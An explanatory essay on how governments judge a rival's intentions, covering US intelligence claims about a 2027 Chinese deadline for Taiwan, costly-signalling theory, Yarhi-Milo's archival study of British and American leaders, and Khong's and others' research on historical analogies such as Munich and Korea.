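# How officials read a rival's intentions from historical analogies and a few sources

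## What does it take to judge a rival's intentions?

When governments buy weapons, sign or refuse treaties, restrict exports or promise to defend allies, they act partly on a guess about whether a rival wants more territory and influence or would settle for what it has. Political scientists have used archives to study how officials make these judgments. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013), for example, draws on some 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports. The same problem now arises in artificial intelligence policy. US officials have to decide whether China is racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, and governments have to decide how far to believe what companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic announce about their own plans.

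An *intention* is what an actor plans to do, including what it would do only under certain conditions. A *capability* is what the actor is able to do. A *stated aim* is what the actor says it means to do, in public or in official documents. A state can own missiles it has no plan to fire, announce a goal its leaders have privately dropped, or plan a war it does not yet have the ships to fight. People who follow foreign affairs know this but still mistake one for another, as in the claim that China will invade Taiwan in 2027.

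### The order to be ready by 2027

China regards self-governing Taiwan as part of its territory and has never ruled out taking it by force. In 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, then commander of US forces in the Indo-Pacific, gave a warning that led people in Washington to speak of the "Davidson window", which Fox News describes as a narrowing period within which China would become able to move against the island. In September 2022, according to Taiwan News, CIA deputy director David Cohen gave a specific year, telling a CNN correspondent that Xi Jinping, China's leader, wanted the capability by 2027 to take control of Taiwan by force. Cohen added that US intelligence did not believe Xi had decided when, or whether, to use it.

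The best-known version came five months later from Cohen's superior, William Burns, in a talk at Georgetown University. As Radio Free Asia's *CIA director* reported, Burns said the United States knew "as a matter of intelligence" that Xi had ordered his armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), to be ready to invade by 2027, the centenary of the PLA's founding. He immediately added that this did not mean Xi had decided to invade in 2027 or any other year. Later that month he repeated both points on American television and added, according to DW's *China has doubts on ability to invade Taiwan, CIA chief says* (2023), that Xi and his commanders doubted whether they could carry out an invasion successfully.

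If Burns was right, the order concerned capability. It is some evidence of intention, because a leader who had permanently ruled out force would have less reason to set his army a deadline. But a leader who had decided on war would give this order, and so would one who wanted to use the threat of war in bargaining, or one who wanted to deter a Taiwanese declaration of independence and hoped never to act. Cohen interpreted the order as Xi asking his military to make sure he could act if he wanted to.

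The claim's source also matters. China has never publicly confirmed the order. The two officials who did most to publicize it worked for the same agency, so their agreement adds little, and outsiders can't tell from Burns's phrase whether the CIA had a document, an informant or an inference from several pieces of evidence. Many people dropped his caveat anyway. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Intelligence*, a note for the Arms Control Association, describes a "widespread interpretation" of the Burns statement that the newest US assessment contradicts.

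That assessment appeared on 18 March 2026 in the yearly threat report from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies (ODNI, *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*, 2026). The agencies judged that Chinese leaders "do not currently plan to execute an invasion of Taiwan in 2027" and have no fixed timeline for unification. According to Focus Taiwan's summary, they also wrote that China keeps the option of force, would prefer not to use it, and is steadily building the forces it would need. Army Times' *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027* (2026) also reports the Pentagon's judgment, from a few months earlier, that China was preparing to be able to win a fight for Taiwan by 2027. The two judgments are compatible, because the Pentagon was describing what China wanted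 to be able to do and the agencies were describing what it planned to do, but news reports treated the March assessment as a change of mind.

US thinking has since changed again. A Reuters dispatch of 1 October, carried in The Straits Times as *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026), reports that US officials now consider an invasion before 2028 increasingly unlikely. It relies on four unnamed sources: two serving US officials, one former official and one other person familiar with the matter. They gave two main reasons. First, an anti-corruption purge has set back the PLA's preparations and left the Central Military Commission with only two active members, including Xi, down from seven. Second, Beijing wants to see who wins Taiwan's 2028 election. If the governing Democratic Progressive Party wins a fourth term, especially under President Lai Ching-te,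 the sources expect Beijing to consider force more seriously. They disagreed about how much the US presidential election that year would matter. Officials say Xi has not withdrawn the 2027 goal.

One of those reasons is about capability, and the other is about a condition that is still unresolved. Neither is a finding that China has given up the idea. Reading the October report that way would repeat, in the opposite direction, the mistake of those who heard an invasion date in Burns's remarks.

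### Why intentions are hard to know

Intentions are hard to judge partly because a plan may exist only in the heads of a few people. An air force needs runways, hangars and exercises, which satellites can photograph, but people can decide on a plan without any of these. Yarhi-Milo quotes George Tenet, a former CIA director, as saying that his agency knew roughly how many aircraft and warheads the Soviet Union had, and where, but was always better at counting heads "than divining what is going on inside them."

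Often a rival also has no settled plan. Yarhi-Milo sorts the intentions that observers ascribe to a rival into three kinds: *expansionist*, for a state determined to extend its power beyond its borders; *status quo*, for one that only wants to keep its relative position; and *opportunistic*, for one that would like more power but will not try to get it while the likely losses look high. Whether an opportunistic state intends to attack has no plain yes-or-no answer, because its intention changes with what its neighbours do, and with elections, purges and the state of its army. This is why the March assessment includes the word "currently". An estimate can be right when analysts sign it and wrong half a year later, even if they made no error.

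Rivals also have an incentive to lie. An aggressor gains time by seeming peaceful, and a weak state may be safer if it seems ready to fight. Donald Trump said in 2025 that Xi Jinping had told him China would not invade Taiwan while Trump was in office. Xi would have had good reason to say this whether or not he meant it.

A rival's intentions can be hard to establish even in hindsight. Yarhi-Milo does not judge whether the officials she studied were correct, because she would first have to establish what the leaders of Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union truly believed their own intentions to be. Sebastian Rosato's *Intentions in Great Power Politics*, as İrfan describes it in *BOOK REVIEW*, argues that states cannot put aside their suspicions and come to trust one another, and that people who foresee a rosy future for the United States and China are mistaken. Even if Rosato is right that states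 cannot be certain of each other's intentions, governments still have to act on some estimate, and some uncertain estimates are better than others.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

The standard theory of how to judge a rival's intentions better comes from economics. *Cheap talk* is a statement that carries no penalty for the speaker if it proves false. A *costly signal* is a statement or act that leaves the sender worse off, either immediately or if they back down, so an insincere sender is less likely to send it.

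Suppose a government thinks a rival is equally likely to be peaceful or aggressive, and the rival's leader gives a speech about peace. If nine in ten leaders of either kind would give that speech, the government's estimate stays at 50 per cent. Now suppose the rival pulls its army out of a neighbouring country, and that six in ten peaceful leaders would do this but only one in ten aggressive ones. Of a hundred such rivals, fifty are peaceful and thirty of those withdraw; fifty are aggressive and five of those withdraw. Thirty of the thirty-five that withdraw are peaceful, so the estimated chance that the rival is peaceful rises from 50 per cent to about 86.

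The act is informative because of the gap between six in ten and one in ten. Expense matters only because it usually produces such a gap, and an expensive act that doesn't produce one is as uninformative as a speech. For example, an aggressor with an empty treasury may bring an army home to save money. According to a US official cited in The Straits Times, Chinese military exercises were smaller and less threatening in 2025 than in the years before. That could be restraint, but the official also suggested that Chinese commanders were dissatisfied with their own readiness, which would explain the smaller exercises just as well. Game theorists have also described conditions under which cheap talk is informative, mainly where speaker and listener share some interests, so the advice to ignore it has exceptions.

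### What leaders and agencies actually look at

Observers ought to reason this way. Yarhi-Milo used archival documents and interviews with former officials to check whether they do. She studied three cases: British judgments of Nazi Germany from 1934 to 1939, American judgments of the Soviet Union in Jimmy Carter's administration from 1977 to 1980, and American judgments of it in Ronald Reagan's second term, up to 1988.

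Two existing accounts competed with hers. On the *capabilities thesis*, observers read a state's intentions from its armed forces, especially from whether those forces are growing or shrinking relative to their own. On the *behaviour thesis*, they read intentions from costly acts other than arming: joining or leaving a binding international institution, sending troops into a weaker country or bringing them home, or signing an arms control agreement. An arms control treaty helps distinguish the two theses because opinions should shift when the missiles are actually removed if the capabilities thesis is right, but at the signing if the behaviour thesis is right.

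Her *selective attention thesis* is that different observers look at different evidence. Leaders give weight to information that fits their expectations and their private theories of how states behave. They also give weight to vivid information, meaning whatever is concrete, personal and emotionally involving, especially a meeting with the other side's leader. Intelligence agencies put most of their effort into counting weapons, which they can track for years, so they reason from that knowledge when asked about intentions.

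To choose between the three theses, Yarhi-Milo first checked whether officials' views changed when each thesis implied they should. She then traced the reasons officials gave in minutes, memoranda and estimates. Finally, she compared leaders with their own agencies, because only the selective attention thesis implies a systematic difference between them.

The clearest disagreement over the same facts was in the Carter administration. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, had concluded by early 1979 that Soviet interventions in Africa were part of an expansionist "grand design". Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, thought the Soviet government was taking opportunities as they arose. Carter wavered until the Soviet army invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. He then said the invasion had changed his opinion of Soviet goals more than anything else during his time in office. Vance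 kept his view and called the invasion an aberration.

The invasion was costly by any definition, so cost alone cannot explain why it changed one man's view and not the other's. Yarhi-Milo attributes part of the difference to Carter's feelings. He had met the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, in Vienna that June and had come home believing that they understood each other. When Brezhnev claimed that the Afghan government had asked for the troops, Carter took it as an insult to his intelligence. Yarhi-Milo also notes that none of the three men based his judgment of Soviet intentions on the Soviet arms build-up, although it would have helped Brzezinski's case.

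Reagan's second term should have suited the behaviour thesis best, because Mikhail Gorbachev took so many steps that required sacrifice. He accepted unequal cuts in medium- and intermediate-range missiles in 1987, announced a withdrawal from Afghanistan in February 1988 and later that year proposed competitive elections with secret ballots. Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz, cited such acts as reasons for changing their minds. But Reagan also gave Gorbachev credit for gestures that required little sacrifice, such as exit permits for people on lists that Reagan had handed him, and he wrote openly that a chemistry between the two men had produced something close to friendship. Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defense until late 1987, wrote in 1990 that neither the missile treaty nor the Afghan withdrawal meant Moscow had given up its "long-term aggressive designs". A hawk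 can always reason that a reassuring act serves the rival's economic needs, or is a trick. Meanwhile the US defence establishment still believed that Soviet military power was growing, so a president who judged by capabilities would have had no reason to soften when Reagan did.

In Britain, vivid evidence misled the prime minister, Neville Chamberlain. After meeting Adolf Hitler in September 1938, he wrote to his sister that he had seen hardness and ruthlessness in Hitler's face but thought him someone "who could be relied upon when he had given his word." He told the Cabinet much the same. Some ministers were sceptical and pointed to the promises Hitler had already broken. Chamberlain gave up his view only after Germany invaded the rest of Czechoslovakia in March 1939, a costly act that also broke assurances Hitler had given him in person.

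Robert Vansittart, the senior civil servant at the Foreign Office, had judged Hitler's intentions much more accurately and much earlier. By mid-1934 he believed that Hitler was determined to overturn the order in Eastern Europe soon. He based this on Germany's past actions, the militarisation of its society, Hitler's writings, and daily German speeches and broadcasts. Many of the statements he relied on committed Germany to nothing, but they were still informative, perhaps because the people making them were addressing Germans and had less reason to disguise what they wanted.

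In all three cases, the intelligence agencies judged the rival's intentions by counting its military forces. Between 1977 and 1980, the CIA and the State Department's intelligence bureau thought the Soviets were opportunistic, while the Defense Intelligence Agency and the military services' own agencies thought they were expansionist. Both camps argued from Soviet strength, and those who rated it higher expected more aggression. In the Reagan years, the joint US estimates treated Gorbachev's concessions as tactics. The agencies did not revise that view until mid-1989, about a year after the president had, and five days after the Berlin Wall fell they issued an estimate that still described the intentions of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, as hostile. They had overestimated Soviet strategic forces, which led them to overestimate Soviet hostility. Their method was also circular, because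 analysts used assumptions about Soviet aims to project Soviet forces and then inferred Soviet aims from the projection.

The British Chiefs of Staff show how this way of reasoning can go wrong. They expected Germany to decide on war with Britain according to its military readiness. In April 1938 they estimated that it would not be ready before January 1942, but war began in September 1939. Yarhi-Milo treats this evidence cautiously because the Foreign Office was responsible for political intelligence and the Chiefs seldom discussed intentions.

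She finds strong support for selective attention in every case. The behaviour thesis explains leaders' judgments moderately well and agencies' judgments badly, while the capabilities thesis fits the agencies but largely fails for the leaders they advised. She does not reject costly signalling, since some costly acts did change some minds, but she disputes the assumption that observers will notice such acts or agree on which ones are costly.

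Reagan's impressions served him better than his agencies' inventories did, but that does not mean leaders should trust their impressions. Chamberlain used the same method and was catastrophically wrong. Interviewed by Debenedetti (2016) in *Q&A*, Yarhi-Milo called the inference from personal meetings "highly biased" and recalled George W. Bush saying that he had looked Vladimir Putin in the eye and seen his soul. She also faulted the agencies for explaining their thinking so poorly to decision-makers.

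The study has an obvious limit, which its author acknowledges: all three cases involve Western democracies reading adversaries that were not democracies. She replies that the available records from non-democratic governments do not let a historian reconstruct what their officials thought as they judged a rival. That is a fair defence of her choice of cases, but the study still leaves out how non-democratic governments judge rivals, which matters for anyone who wants to know how Beijing reads Washington. The events that changed leaders' minds most sharply, Afghanistan for Carter and Czechoslovakia for Chamberlain, were also both vivid and costly, and three cases are too few to separate the effects of the two. Global Policy's *Book Review* of the 2014 book that grew out of the research notes that she does not present her conclusions as definitive.

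Still, the pattern is recognisable in 2026. In their March assessment of Taiwan, the intelligence agencies stressed that Chinese officials see an amphibious invasion as extremely challenging, with a substantial risk of failure. That is largely a point about capability, whereas the president had cited what Xi told him.

Officials can count a rival's weapons and meet its leader and still not know what it plans to do. They may then turn to two shortcuts. One is historical analogy, in which they liken the rival to an earlier one and expect it to behave the same way, as people do when they call a concession "another Munich". The other is the single source, an informant or document that seems to come from inside the rival's government. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, for example, an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball seemed to offer American analysts a view of the country's weapons programmes.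 Such a source appears to reveal what the rival keeps private. An analogy, less visibly, gives officials a theory of what sort of state they are facing, and in Yarhi-Milo's cases such theories helped determine which signals leaders noticed.

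## How does a historical analogy produce a reading of a rival?

Officials who liken a rival to Hitler are reasoning by historical analogy. In *Analogies at War*, Khong (1992) defines a historical analogy as the inference that two events alike in one respect may be alike in another, and writes it as AX:BX::AY:BY. Event A had features X and Y, and event B has X, so B probably has Y too. A is the *source case*, the past event someone reasons from, and B is the *target case*, the present situation they are reasoning about.

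Henry Cabot Lodge, the US ambassador to South Vietnam, made such an inference on 21 July 1965, when President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers were debating whether to send 100,000 troops there. Lodge said that staying out carried the greater risk of a third world war, and asked, "Can't we see the similarity to our own indolence at Munich?" At Munich, in September 1938, Britain and France had agreed to let Germany take the Sudetenland, a border region of Czechoslovakia, and war followed within a year. As Khong sets out the argument, Western indolence (X) had led to appeasement at Munich (A), which ended in a world war (Y). Western indolence was now leading to appeasement in Vietnam (B), so it too would end in a world war.

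Lodge's argument depended on what the governments in Hanoi and Beijing wanted, which he did not mention. Giving way in 1938 led to a larger war because Hitler wanted much more than the Sudetenland. If North Vietnam wanted only South Vietnam, giving way in 1965 would not lead to a world war in the same way. Anyone who accepted Lodge's conclusion therefore also accepted that somebody in Hanoi or Beijing had ambitions like Hitler's, and Lodge had offered no evidence for that.

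### From a remembered case to an aim

Psychologists divide reasoning by analogy into steps. In the version in *If Saddam Is Hitler Then Who Is George Bush?* (Spellman and Holyoak, 1992), a person recalls a source case, matches its elements to those of the target case, uses the matches to infer something new about the target, and then checks the inference against what they know about the target, adjusting it if necessary.

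Their example is the crisis that began when Iraq, under Saddam Hussein, invaded Kuwait in 1990. If Iraq's attack on Kuwait corresponds to Germany's attack on Poland, then Iraq corresponds to Germany, Kuwait to Poland, and Saddam to Hitler. A person using the analogy can then infer that Saddam has Hitler's aims. American hawks did this when they warned that Saddam would take over other countries unless someone stopped him. The last step, checking the inference, is hard when it concerns an aim, because officials use the analogy precisely when they can't look up Saddam's aims.

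*Surface similarity* between two cases is a resemblance in noticeable features that may not have affected the outcome, such as the region, the leader's manner or the type of government. *Structural similarity* is a resemblance in how the parts of each case affect each other. In both cases, for example, one state's concession might convince the other that it is weak and lead to new demands. According to the research that Spellman and Holyoak review, surface similarity strongly influences which case people recall, while structural similarity matters more when they compare the two cases. The division isn't perfect, but it means that an official can recall an unsuitable case because of a surface resemblance and then reason from it carefully.

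Even a careful comparison requires choosing which differences to ignore. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* (2025) discusses people who liken a Russian seizure of eastern Ukraine to the German seizure of the Sudetenland. Anyone who draws that analogy assumes, among other things, that Russia's nuclear weapons, which Nazi Germany lacked, don't matter. That view is defensible, but it is harder to defend than the simple statement that Ukraine is another Munich.

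Officials sometimes assume a rival's aim in the very analogy they use to infer it. Anthony Eden, the British prime minister, compared Egypt's seizure of the Suez Canal in 1956 with Hitler's occupation of the Rhineland. In Khong's paraphrase, the two events were alike in that both were "opening gambits in a larger plot". To describe the seizure that way, Eden had to assume that Egypt had a larger aim, which the comparison was supposed to show.

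### Khong's six tasks

Khong argues that policymakers use analogies for six tasks. Analogies help them define the situation, judge the stakes and find a remedy, and then assess each option's chance of success, morality and dangers. Only the first task openly concerns the rival's character, but most of the others also depend on it. The stakes are higher if the rival will go on to attack others, pressure is more likely to succeed if the rival has limited resolve, and the dangers depend partly on which of the rival's friends will fight.

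Khong's main case is the American decision to fight in Vietnam. Since 1954 Vietnam had had a communist government in the North, with its capital at Hanoi, and an American-backed one in the South, which was losing ground to insurgents whom Hanoi supported. Early in 1965 Johnson ordered sustained bombing of the North, and in July he committed a large ground force to the South. Khong used declassified documents and interviewed many of the officials involved. He concentrates on three analogies: the Korean War, Munich and Dien Bien Phu, the French base in northern Vietnam whose fall in May 1954 ended France's war there. Their answers to the six tasks were roughly these:

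| Task | Korea, 1950–53 | Munich, 1938 | Dien Bien Phu, 1954 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation | A communist North is attacking a non-communist South | An aggressor is testing whether the democracies will resist | Nationalists are fighting a foreign army |
| Stakes | The region, and America's word to its allies | A world war | Less than Washington supposes |
| Remedy | Fight, within limits | Make no concessions | Negotiate a way out |
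| Chance of success | Good | Good, if resistance comes early | Poor |
| Morality | Right to defend the victim | Wrong to abandon the victim | Doubtful |
| Danger | China joins the war | Delay makes the war larger | A long war that the public tires of |

### Hanoi and Beijing in 1965

The Munich analogy implied that the enemy would not stop on its own. In a speech at Johns Hopkins University in April 1965, Johnson said that Beijing was urging on the rulers in Hanoi and that the appetite of aggression is never satisfied. It was unclear whether Hanoi or Beijing corresponded to Hitler, but the argument did not depend on the answer. The analogy ruled out concessions but gave little guidance on how to fight. An official who believed in it could have supported either a small force in the South or an invasion of the North.

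Officials drew more specific answers from the Korean analogy. North Korea had invaded the South in 1950, an American-led force had driven it back, and in 1953 the communist side had accepted an armistice. Officials who reasoned from Korea saw Hanoi as an aggressor that would settle once its losses grew too heavy. They also used Korea to read Beijing's intentions. General Douglas MacArthur had been unwilling to reconsider his advance when his superiors told him that China might enter the war if he went too far north, and late in 1950 Chinese troops attacked in great numbers. The lesson for 1965 was that China would probably stay out of a limited war but would fight if the United States threatened to destroy North Vietnam. This judgment directly affected policy. *Analogies at War* links the Korean analogy to the choice of gradual escalation. The bombing started at a low level and increased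 in steps, and American troops fought in the South without invading the North.

George Ball, the under secretary of state, argued from the French defeat in Vietnam. He thought the Vietnamese communists were fighting for their country's independence and would accept heavier losses, for longer, than a foreign power would. He concluded that bombing would not bring them to terms. He also saw China as less important, because it had supplied the communists against France but the determination to fight was their own.

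Both sides thoroughly tested the analogies they disagreed with. In October 1964 Ball wrote a long memorandum that listed ways South Vietnam differed from Korea. In Korea the United States had a United Nations mandate and a stable South Korean government, and it faced an open invasion, whereas Hanoi was infiltrating men and supplies into an insurgency. On 30 June 1965 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, sent Johnson a memorandum on whether France's experience was a useful analogy. He thought it was not, because France had been a colonial power fighting a war its own public disliked, while the United States was helping a people who had asked for help. At the meeting on 21 July, Bundy, Secretary of State Dean Rusk and Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara attacked Ball's case one after another before Lodge brought up Munich.

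Ball's reading of Hanoi held up best. North Vietnam did not settle for a divided country, and it took the South in 1975. The reading of Beijing based on the Korean War is harder to judge. China sent some 300,000 engineering and anti-aircraft troops to North Vietnam over several years but did not send infantry to fight in the South. An official who reasoned from Korea would have expected this in a limited war. But the United States never invaded the North, so nobody learned whether China would have fought to save it.

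The Korean and Munich analogies also supported each other less than they seemed to. President Harry Truman had compared the Korean War to the 1930s from the start. In a July 1950 speech, he told Congress that appeasement leads only to further aggression and eventually to war (quoted in Ghilani, Luminet and Klein, 2022, *When History Seems to Repeat Itself*). An official in 1965 who noticed that Korea and Munich both pointed to an expanding aggressor was therefore partly counting the same judgment twice.

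### Which events people recall

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis gave the standard account of why officials recall some events and not others. They draw on first-hand experience, on the events that marked their generation when it was becoming politically aware, and on the last war. They also give more weight to events that mattered greatly to their own country than to events elsewhere. *Parallels, prescience and the past* (Mumford 2015) adds events infamous enough that every generation knows them, which would explain why the Munich analogy remains popular among people too young to remember Munich.

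The officials of 1965 fit this account well. Rusk had been the assistant secretary of state for the Far East when China entered the Korean War. Ball had worked closely with French officials as a lawyer in the 1950s. Someone who knew their careers but nothing about Hanoi could have guessed which war each man would bring up.

*Comparing Iraq to Vietnam* (Schuman and Corning 2006) reports surveys from December 2004 and July 2005 that asked people in five American states whether the Iraq war was more like Vietnam or the Second World War. People alive during the Vietnam War were more likely to choose Vietnam. This was not limited to those who had lived through it in their formative years, so the evidence supports the importance of first-hand memory better than a special effect of youth.

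Jervis wrote that there is "often little reason" to expect the events behind analogies to be the best guides to the future, in a passage quoted in *Learning From Yesterday, Today* (Blair, Lendway and Schwartz 2024). People remember how an event ended without studying what caused it, so they draw lessons that are too general. They also seldom compare several cases before they choose one. For instance, they may never ask how many states with a territorial grievance have stopped once they got what they asked for.

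### What the experiments found

The archives can't show what Lodge would have thought if he had never heard of Munich. In experiments, researchers can compare people's judgments with and without an analogy, though the participants are usually students or members of the public.

Gilovich (1981), in *Seeing the past in the present*, asked 42 political science undergraduates to recommend a response to an invented international crisis. The versions they read differed in details irrelevant to the decision. In one, for example, refugees were escaping in railway boxcars, which recalled the Second World War, and in another they were escaping in small boats, which recalled Vietnam. Students who read the Second World War details recommended stronger intervention, so surface similarity to a past case changed what they wanted to do.

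Forty-two students is a small sample, and Hafner-Burton, Hughes and Victor warn in *The Cognitive Revolution and the Political Psychology of Elite Decision Making* against generalising from students to the people who run governments, because experienced elites are more likely to decide rationally. Gilovich's other two studies partly address this concern by testing people who judged players for a living. He asked 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches to rate invented players, and they gave higher ratings when a description contained an irrelevant comparison with a current professional in the same position. These samples were even smaller, though, and rating football players is different from judging a hostile government.

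Spellman and Holyoak studied the matching step on 17 and 18 January 1991, just after the Gulf War began. They asked students at the University of California, Los Angeles, to suppose that Saddam was Hitler and to name the Second World War counterparts of Iraq, the United States, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and President George H. W. Bush. Of the 122 who tried, many knew too little history to finish, and the main analysis covers 42. Twenty-one of these matched Bush with Franklin Roosevelt and the United States with itself in the 1940s, and 13 matched Bush with Winston Churchill and the United States with Britain. Only eight matched Bush with the leader of one country and the United States with another country. The match for the United States also affected the match for Saudi Arabia. Nobody who matched the United States with Britain also matched Saudi Arabia with Britain, but among the other students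 who found a match for Saudi Arabia, half chose Britain.

In a second experiment, 76 students first read one of four short histories of the war, all accurate but with different emphases. Of the students who read the history that stressed Roosevelt and American supplies, 11 matched Bush and his country with Roosevelt and wartime America, and one matched them with Churchill and Britain. When the history stressed Churchill and Britain, 11 chose Churchill and Britain and two chose Roosevelt and America. So a speaker can change how an audience matches the actors in two wars without saying anything false. Spellman and Holyoak also wrote histories meant to separate leader from country, but 86 per cent of the students they could classify still matched Bush and the United States with a leader and his own country. People wanted the matches to make sense together. This suggests that once an official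 has matched a rival with Hitler, the official will tend to match the other actors to fit, including a flattering match for the official's own leader. But Spellman and Holyoak told the students to assume that Saddam was Hitler, so the experiments do not show how anyone comes to believe it.

Ghilani and colleagues came closest to testing whether an analogy changes what people expect a rival to do. Some participants read that harsh treatment of Germany at Versailles in 1919 had helped cause the Second World War, and others read that appeasement at Munich had. They then read a made-up newspaper article that described American policy in the nuclear negotiations with Iran as either uncompromising or conciliatory, and estimated the chances that Iran would use its nuclear programme for civilian purposes, use it for weapons, or give it up. If the lessons carried over, the Munich readers should have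 trusted Iran less after a conciliatory policy, and the Versailles readers should have trusted it less after an uncompromising one.

Neither the first study, of 132 mostly Belgian students, nor the second, of 392 people in Britain, found a significant overall effect of the historical lesson. In the first study, the expected pattern appeared among participants who said they knew little about the news and Iran. The researchers noticed this only after looking through the data, so they registered it as a prediction before running the second study. The effect again depended on knowledge in that study, but it was not significant among the less informed participants alone. A third study, about an Italian intervention against the Islamic State group, reported an overall effect on expectations of success, but its raw averages run in the opposite direction to the adjusted ones, so the result is hard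 to rely on. Across all four of the researchers' studies, the average effect was a tiny 0.08 of a standard deviation, and about 0.24 among people with below-average knowledge.

This evidence is weaker than confident claims about the power of analogies suggest. A cabinet minister usually follows the news closely but may know very little about a particular rival, and the evidence suggests that analogies are most dangerous in that situation. McNamara wrote in his memoirs that the Johnson administration lacked experts on Vietnam who could make up for its ignorance.

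Blair and colleagues found clearer effects on a different question, whether analogies raise public support for a president's strategy. In three survey experiments between April 2023 and June 2024, with 4,444 Americans in all, they described imaginary crises in 2030 and varied whether the president used an analogy to justify his response. He invoked Munich when China invaded Taiwan, for example, and the Cuban missile crisis when China was building a base in Panama. On average, an analogy raised the share of people who thought the president had chosen the best strategy by 7.4 percentage points. Analogies to Vietnam and to the Philippine–American War, which he used to reject regime change in Iran, had no significant effect, perhaps because they counted against regime change without supporting the strategy he chose.

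In the third experiment, some respondents instead read that the president had a gut feeling that China was expansionist, or that experts at the Defense and State Departments had concluded that it was. The analogy was more persuasive than the gut feeling and about as persuasive as the experts. The largest effect Blair and colleagues measured was a 14.2-point rise in the share who credited the president with good qualities, compared with a 7.8-point rise in the belief that his policy would succeed. These experiments show that analogies help a leader win support, but not that the people who heard "Munich" came to a different view of what China wanted.

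### Do analogies only justify decisions already made?

If analogies are useful for persuading people, officials may decide first and look for a precedent afterwards. Mumford thinks this has become more common since the start of the War on Terror, and that politicians now often choose analogies to serve an ideology. On this view, Lodge had already made up his mind about Vietnam and cited Munich only to make his case more forcefully.

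Khong accepts that leaders use analogies to justify policies but argues that they also think with them. Part of his evidence is that Johnson's advisers used analogies in private, where they had no public to persuade. This helps his case only a little, since officials also try to persuade each other. Lodge, for example, made his remark after three colleagues had attacked Ball's argument, and Khong himself describes it as summing up both their analysis and their impatience.

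A better test is whether an analogy explains the details of a decision. The belief that China would intervene, as it had in Korea in 1950, explains why the administration raised the pressure slowly and kept its army out of North Vietnam, when some of its generals wanted to hit much harder. A wish to stop the spread of communism does not explain those limits, because an official with only that aim could have used Munich to justify almost any kind of intervention. If officials had used the Korean analogy only to justify the policy, there would be no particular reason for the two to match so closely.

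This is a good argument, but it does not exclude other explanations. China was issuing warnings of its own in 1965, and Johnson feared that a full mobilisation would endanger his domestic programme in Congress. A cautious president who had never thought about Korea might have made similar choices. To tell the two explanations apart, a historian would want dated private papers in which an official changes his estimate of the rival after considering an analogy, or gives up a policy after someone shows him that the analogy fails. Ball's list of differences had no such effect on his colleagues. That could mean they believed the Korean analogy too firmly to give it up, or that their decision had never depended on it.

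The experiments count against the strongest version of the objection, because Gilovich's students had no earlier decision to defend and no audience to win over, yet irrelevant details still affected their recommendations. So analogies can influence judgment, though this does not prove that they did so in the White House in 1965. Whether an analogy shaped an official's view of a rival affects how others should assess that view. If Lodge believed that Hanoi or Beijing would keep expanding because of what had happened after Munich, his colleagues could have tested that belief by examining the comparison. If he already believed it before he drew the comparison, they needed to find out where the belief came from.

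## How well have analogies predicted what rivals intended?

Later events or a rival's own files sometimes show whether an official's claim about the rival was right, even if the official only cited a past case and did not reason from it. The five cases below can be checked this way. In the 1930s, in Korea and at Suez, governments compared a new crisis with an old one. American analysts judged Soviet intentions in Cuba from the Soviet Union's earlier conduct, and allies who doubted the American warnings about Ukraine remembered how wrong Washington had been about Iraq. Each case requires separate judgments of how the government read its rival and what policy it chose, because either can be sound when the other is not.

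### Britain, Hitler and the memory of 1914

Many British politicians of the 1930s remembered the First World War as one that nobody had wanted. David Lloyd George, prime minister for the second half of the war, wrote in his memoirs that the nations had "slithered over the brink". Anyone who applied that memory to Hitler would conclude that the main danger was an accidental war. On that view, Germany had grievances, some of them fair, and would rather settle them than fight, so the task was to settle them before a local quarrel drew everyone in.

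In *Perils of Reasoning by Historical Analogy*, a study written at the US Air War College, Jeffrey Record (1998) writes that the British and French governments dreaded a repeat of the First World War and overrated the German air force, whose strength Nazi propagandists had exaggerated. He says they also believed, "or wanted to believe", that Hitler's ambitions stopped at the German-speaking lands, and thought much of what Hitler asked for was legitimate because the peace of 1919 had been too harsh.

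The British were wrong to think that a fair settlement of German grievances would satisfy Hitler. In November 1937 he told his military chiefs that Germany needed more land, would have to take it by force, and should deal with Austria and Czechoslovakia first, according to notes taken by his adjutant, Friedrich Hossbach. Historians still argue about how firm his timetable was, but the aims in the notes went beyond such a settlement, and in March 1939 he occupied Czech lands where few Germans lived.

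It is harder to say how much of the error came from the analogy with 1914. Chamberlain also trusted his personal impression of Hitler, and some people in Britain drew an opposite lesson from the same war. They thought Germany would have held back in 1914 if London had said early and plainly that it would fight, and they wanted to give Hitler that warning.

Record thinks Chamberlain's policy was as bad as his reading of Hitler. He argues that the Czech army, fighting from its fortifications with British and French help, could probably have beaten a German attack in 1938, and that senior German officers who opposed the risk were contemplating Hitler's removal. Chamberlain's defenders answer that Britain used the extra year to build fighters and radar stations. This dispute is about the military balance, so someone could defend the policy and still accept that Chamberlain misjudged Hitler.

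### Truman, Korea and the 1930s

When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, Truman was reminded of the dictators of the 1930s. He believed the Russians were trying "to get Korea by default", betting that Americans were too afraid of a third world war to resist. The comparison implied that Moscow was behind the invasion and would attack elsewhere if it succeeded.

The evidence for Moscow's involvement is good. As Record recounts, Soviet occupation forces had brought Kim Il Sung to Korea in 1945 and put him in power. Kim needed Stalin's permission to attack, and Stalin gave it, along with tanks that the South Koreans had no effective way to stop. But Soviet documents that became available in the 1990s show that Kim had pressed for the war, and that Stalin had refused him in 1949 before agreeing in 1950 on the condition that Mao Zedong, the Chinese leader, agree too. Stalin also did not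 intend to send Soviet troops to fight. His behavior looks more like the opportunism that Yarhi-Milo describes than like Hitler's determination to expand.

So Truman was right about who stood behind the invasion but probably wrong about what kind of rival he faced. The second point can't be settled, because the United States fought and so nobody learned what Stalin would have done after an easy victory. Some of the conclusions the administration drew from its reading were plainly mistaken. In 1951 Dean Rusk, then at the State Department, called Mao's government "a colonial Russian government", but within about ten years Moscow and Beijing were quarrelling in public.

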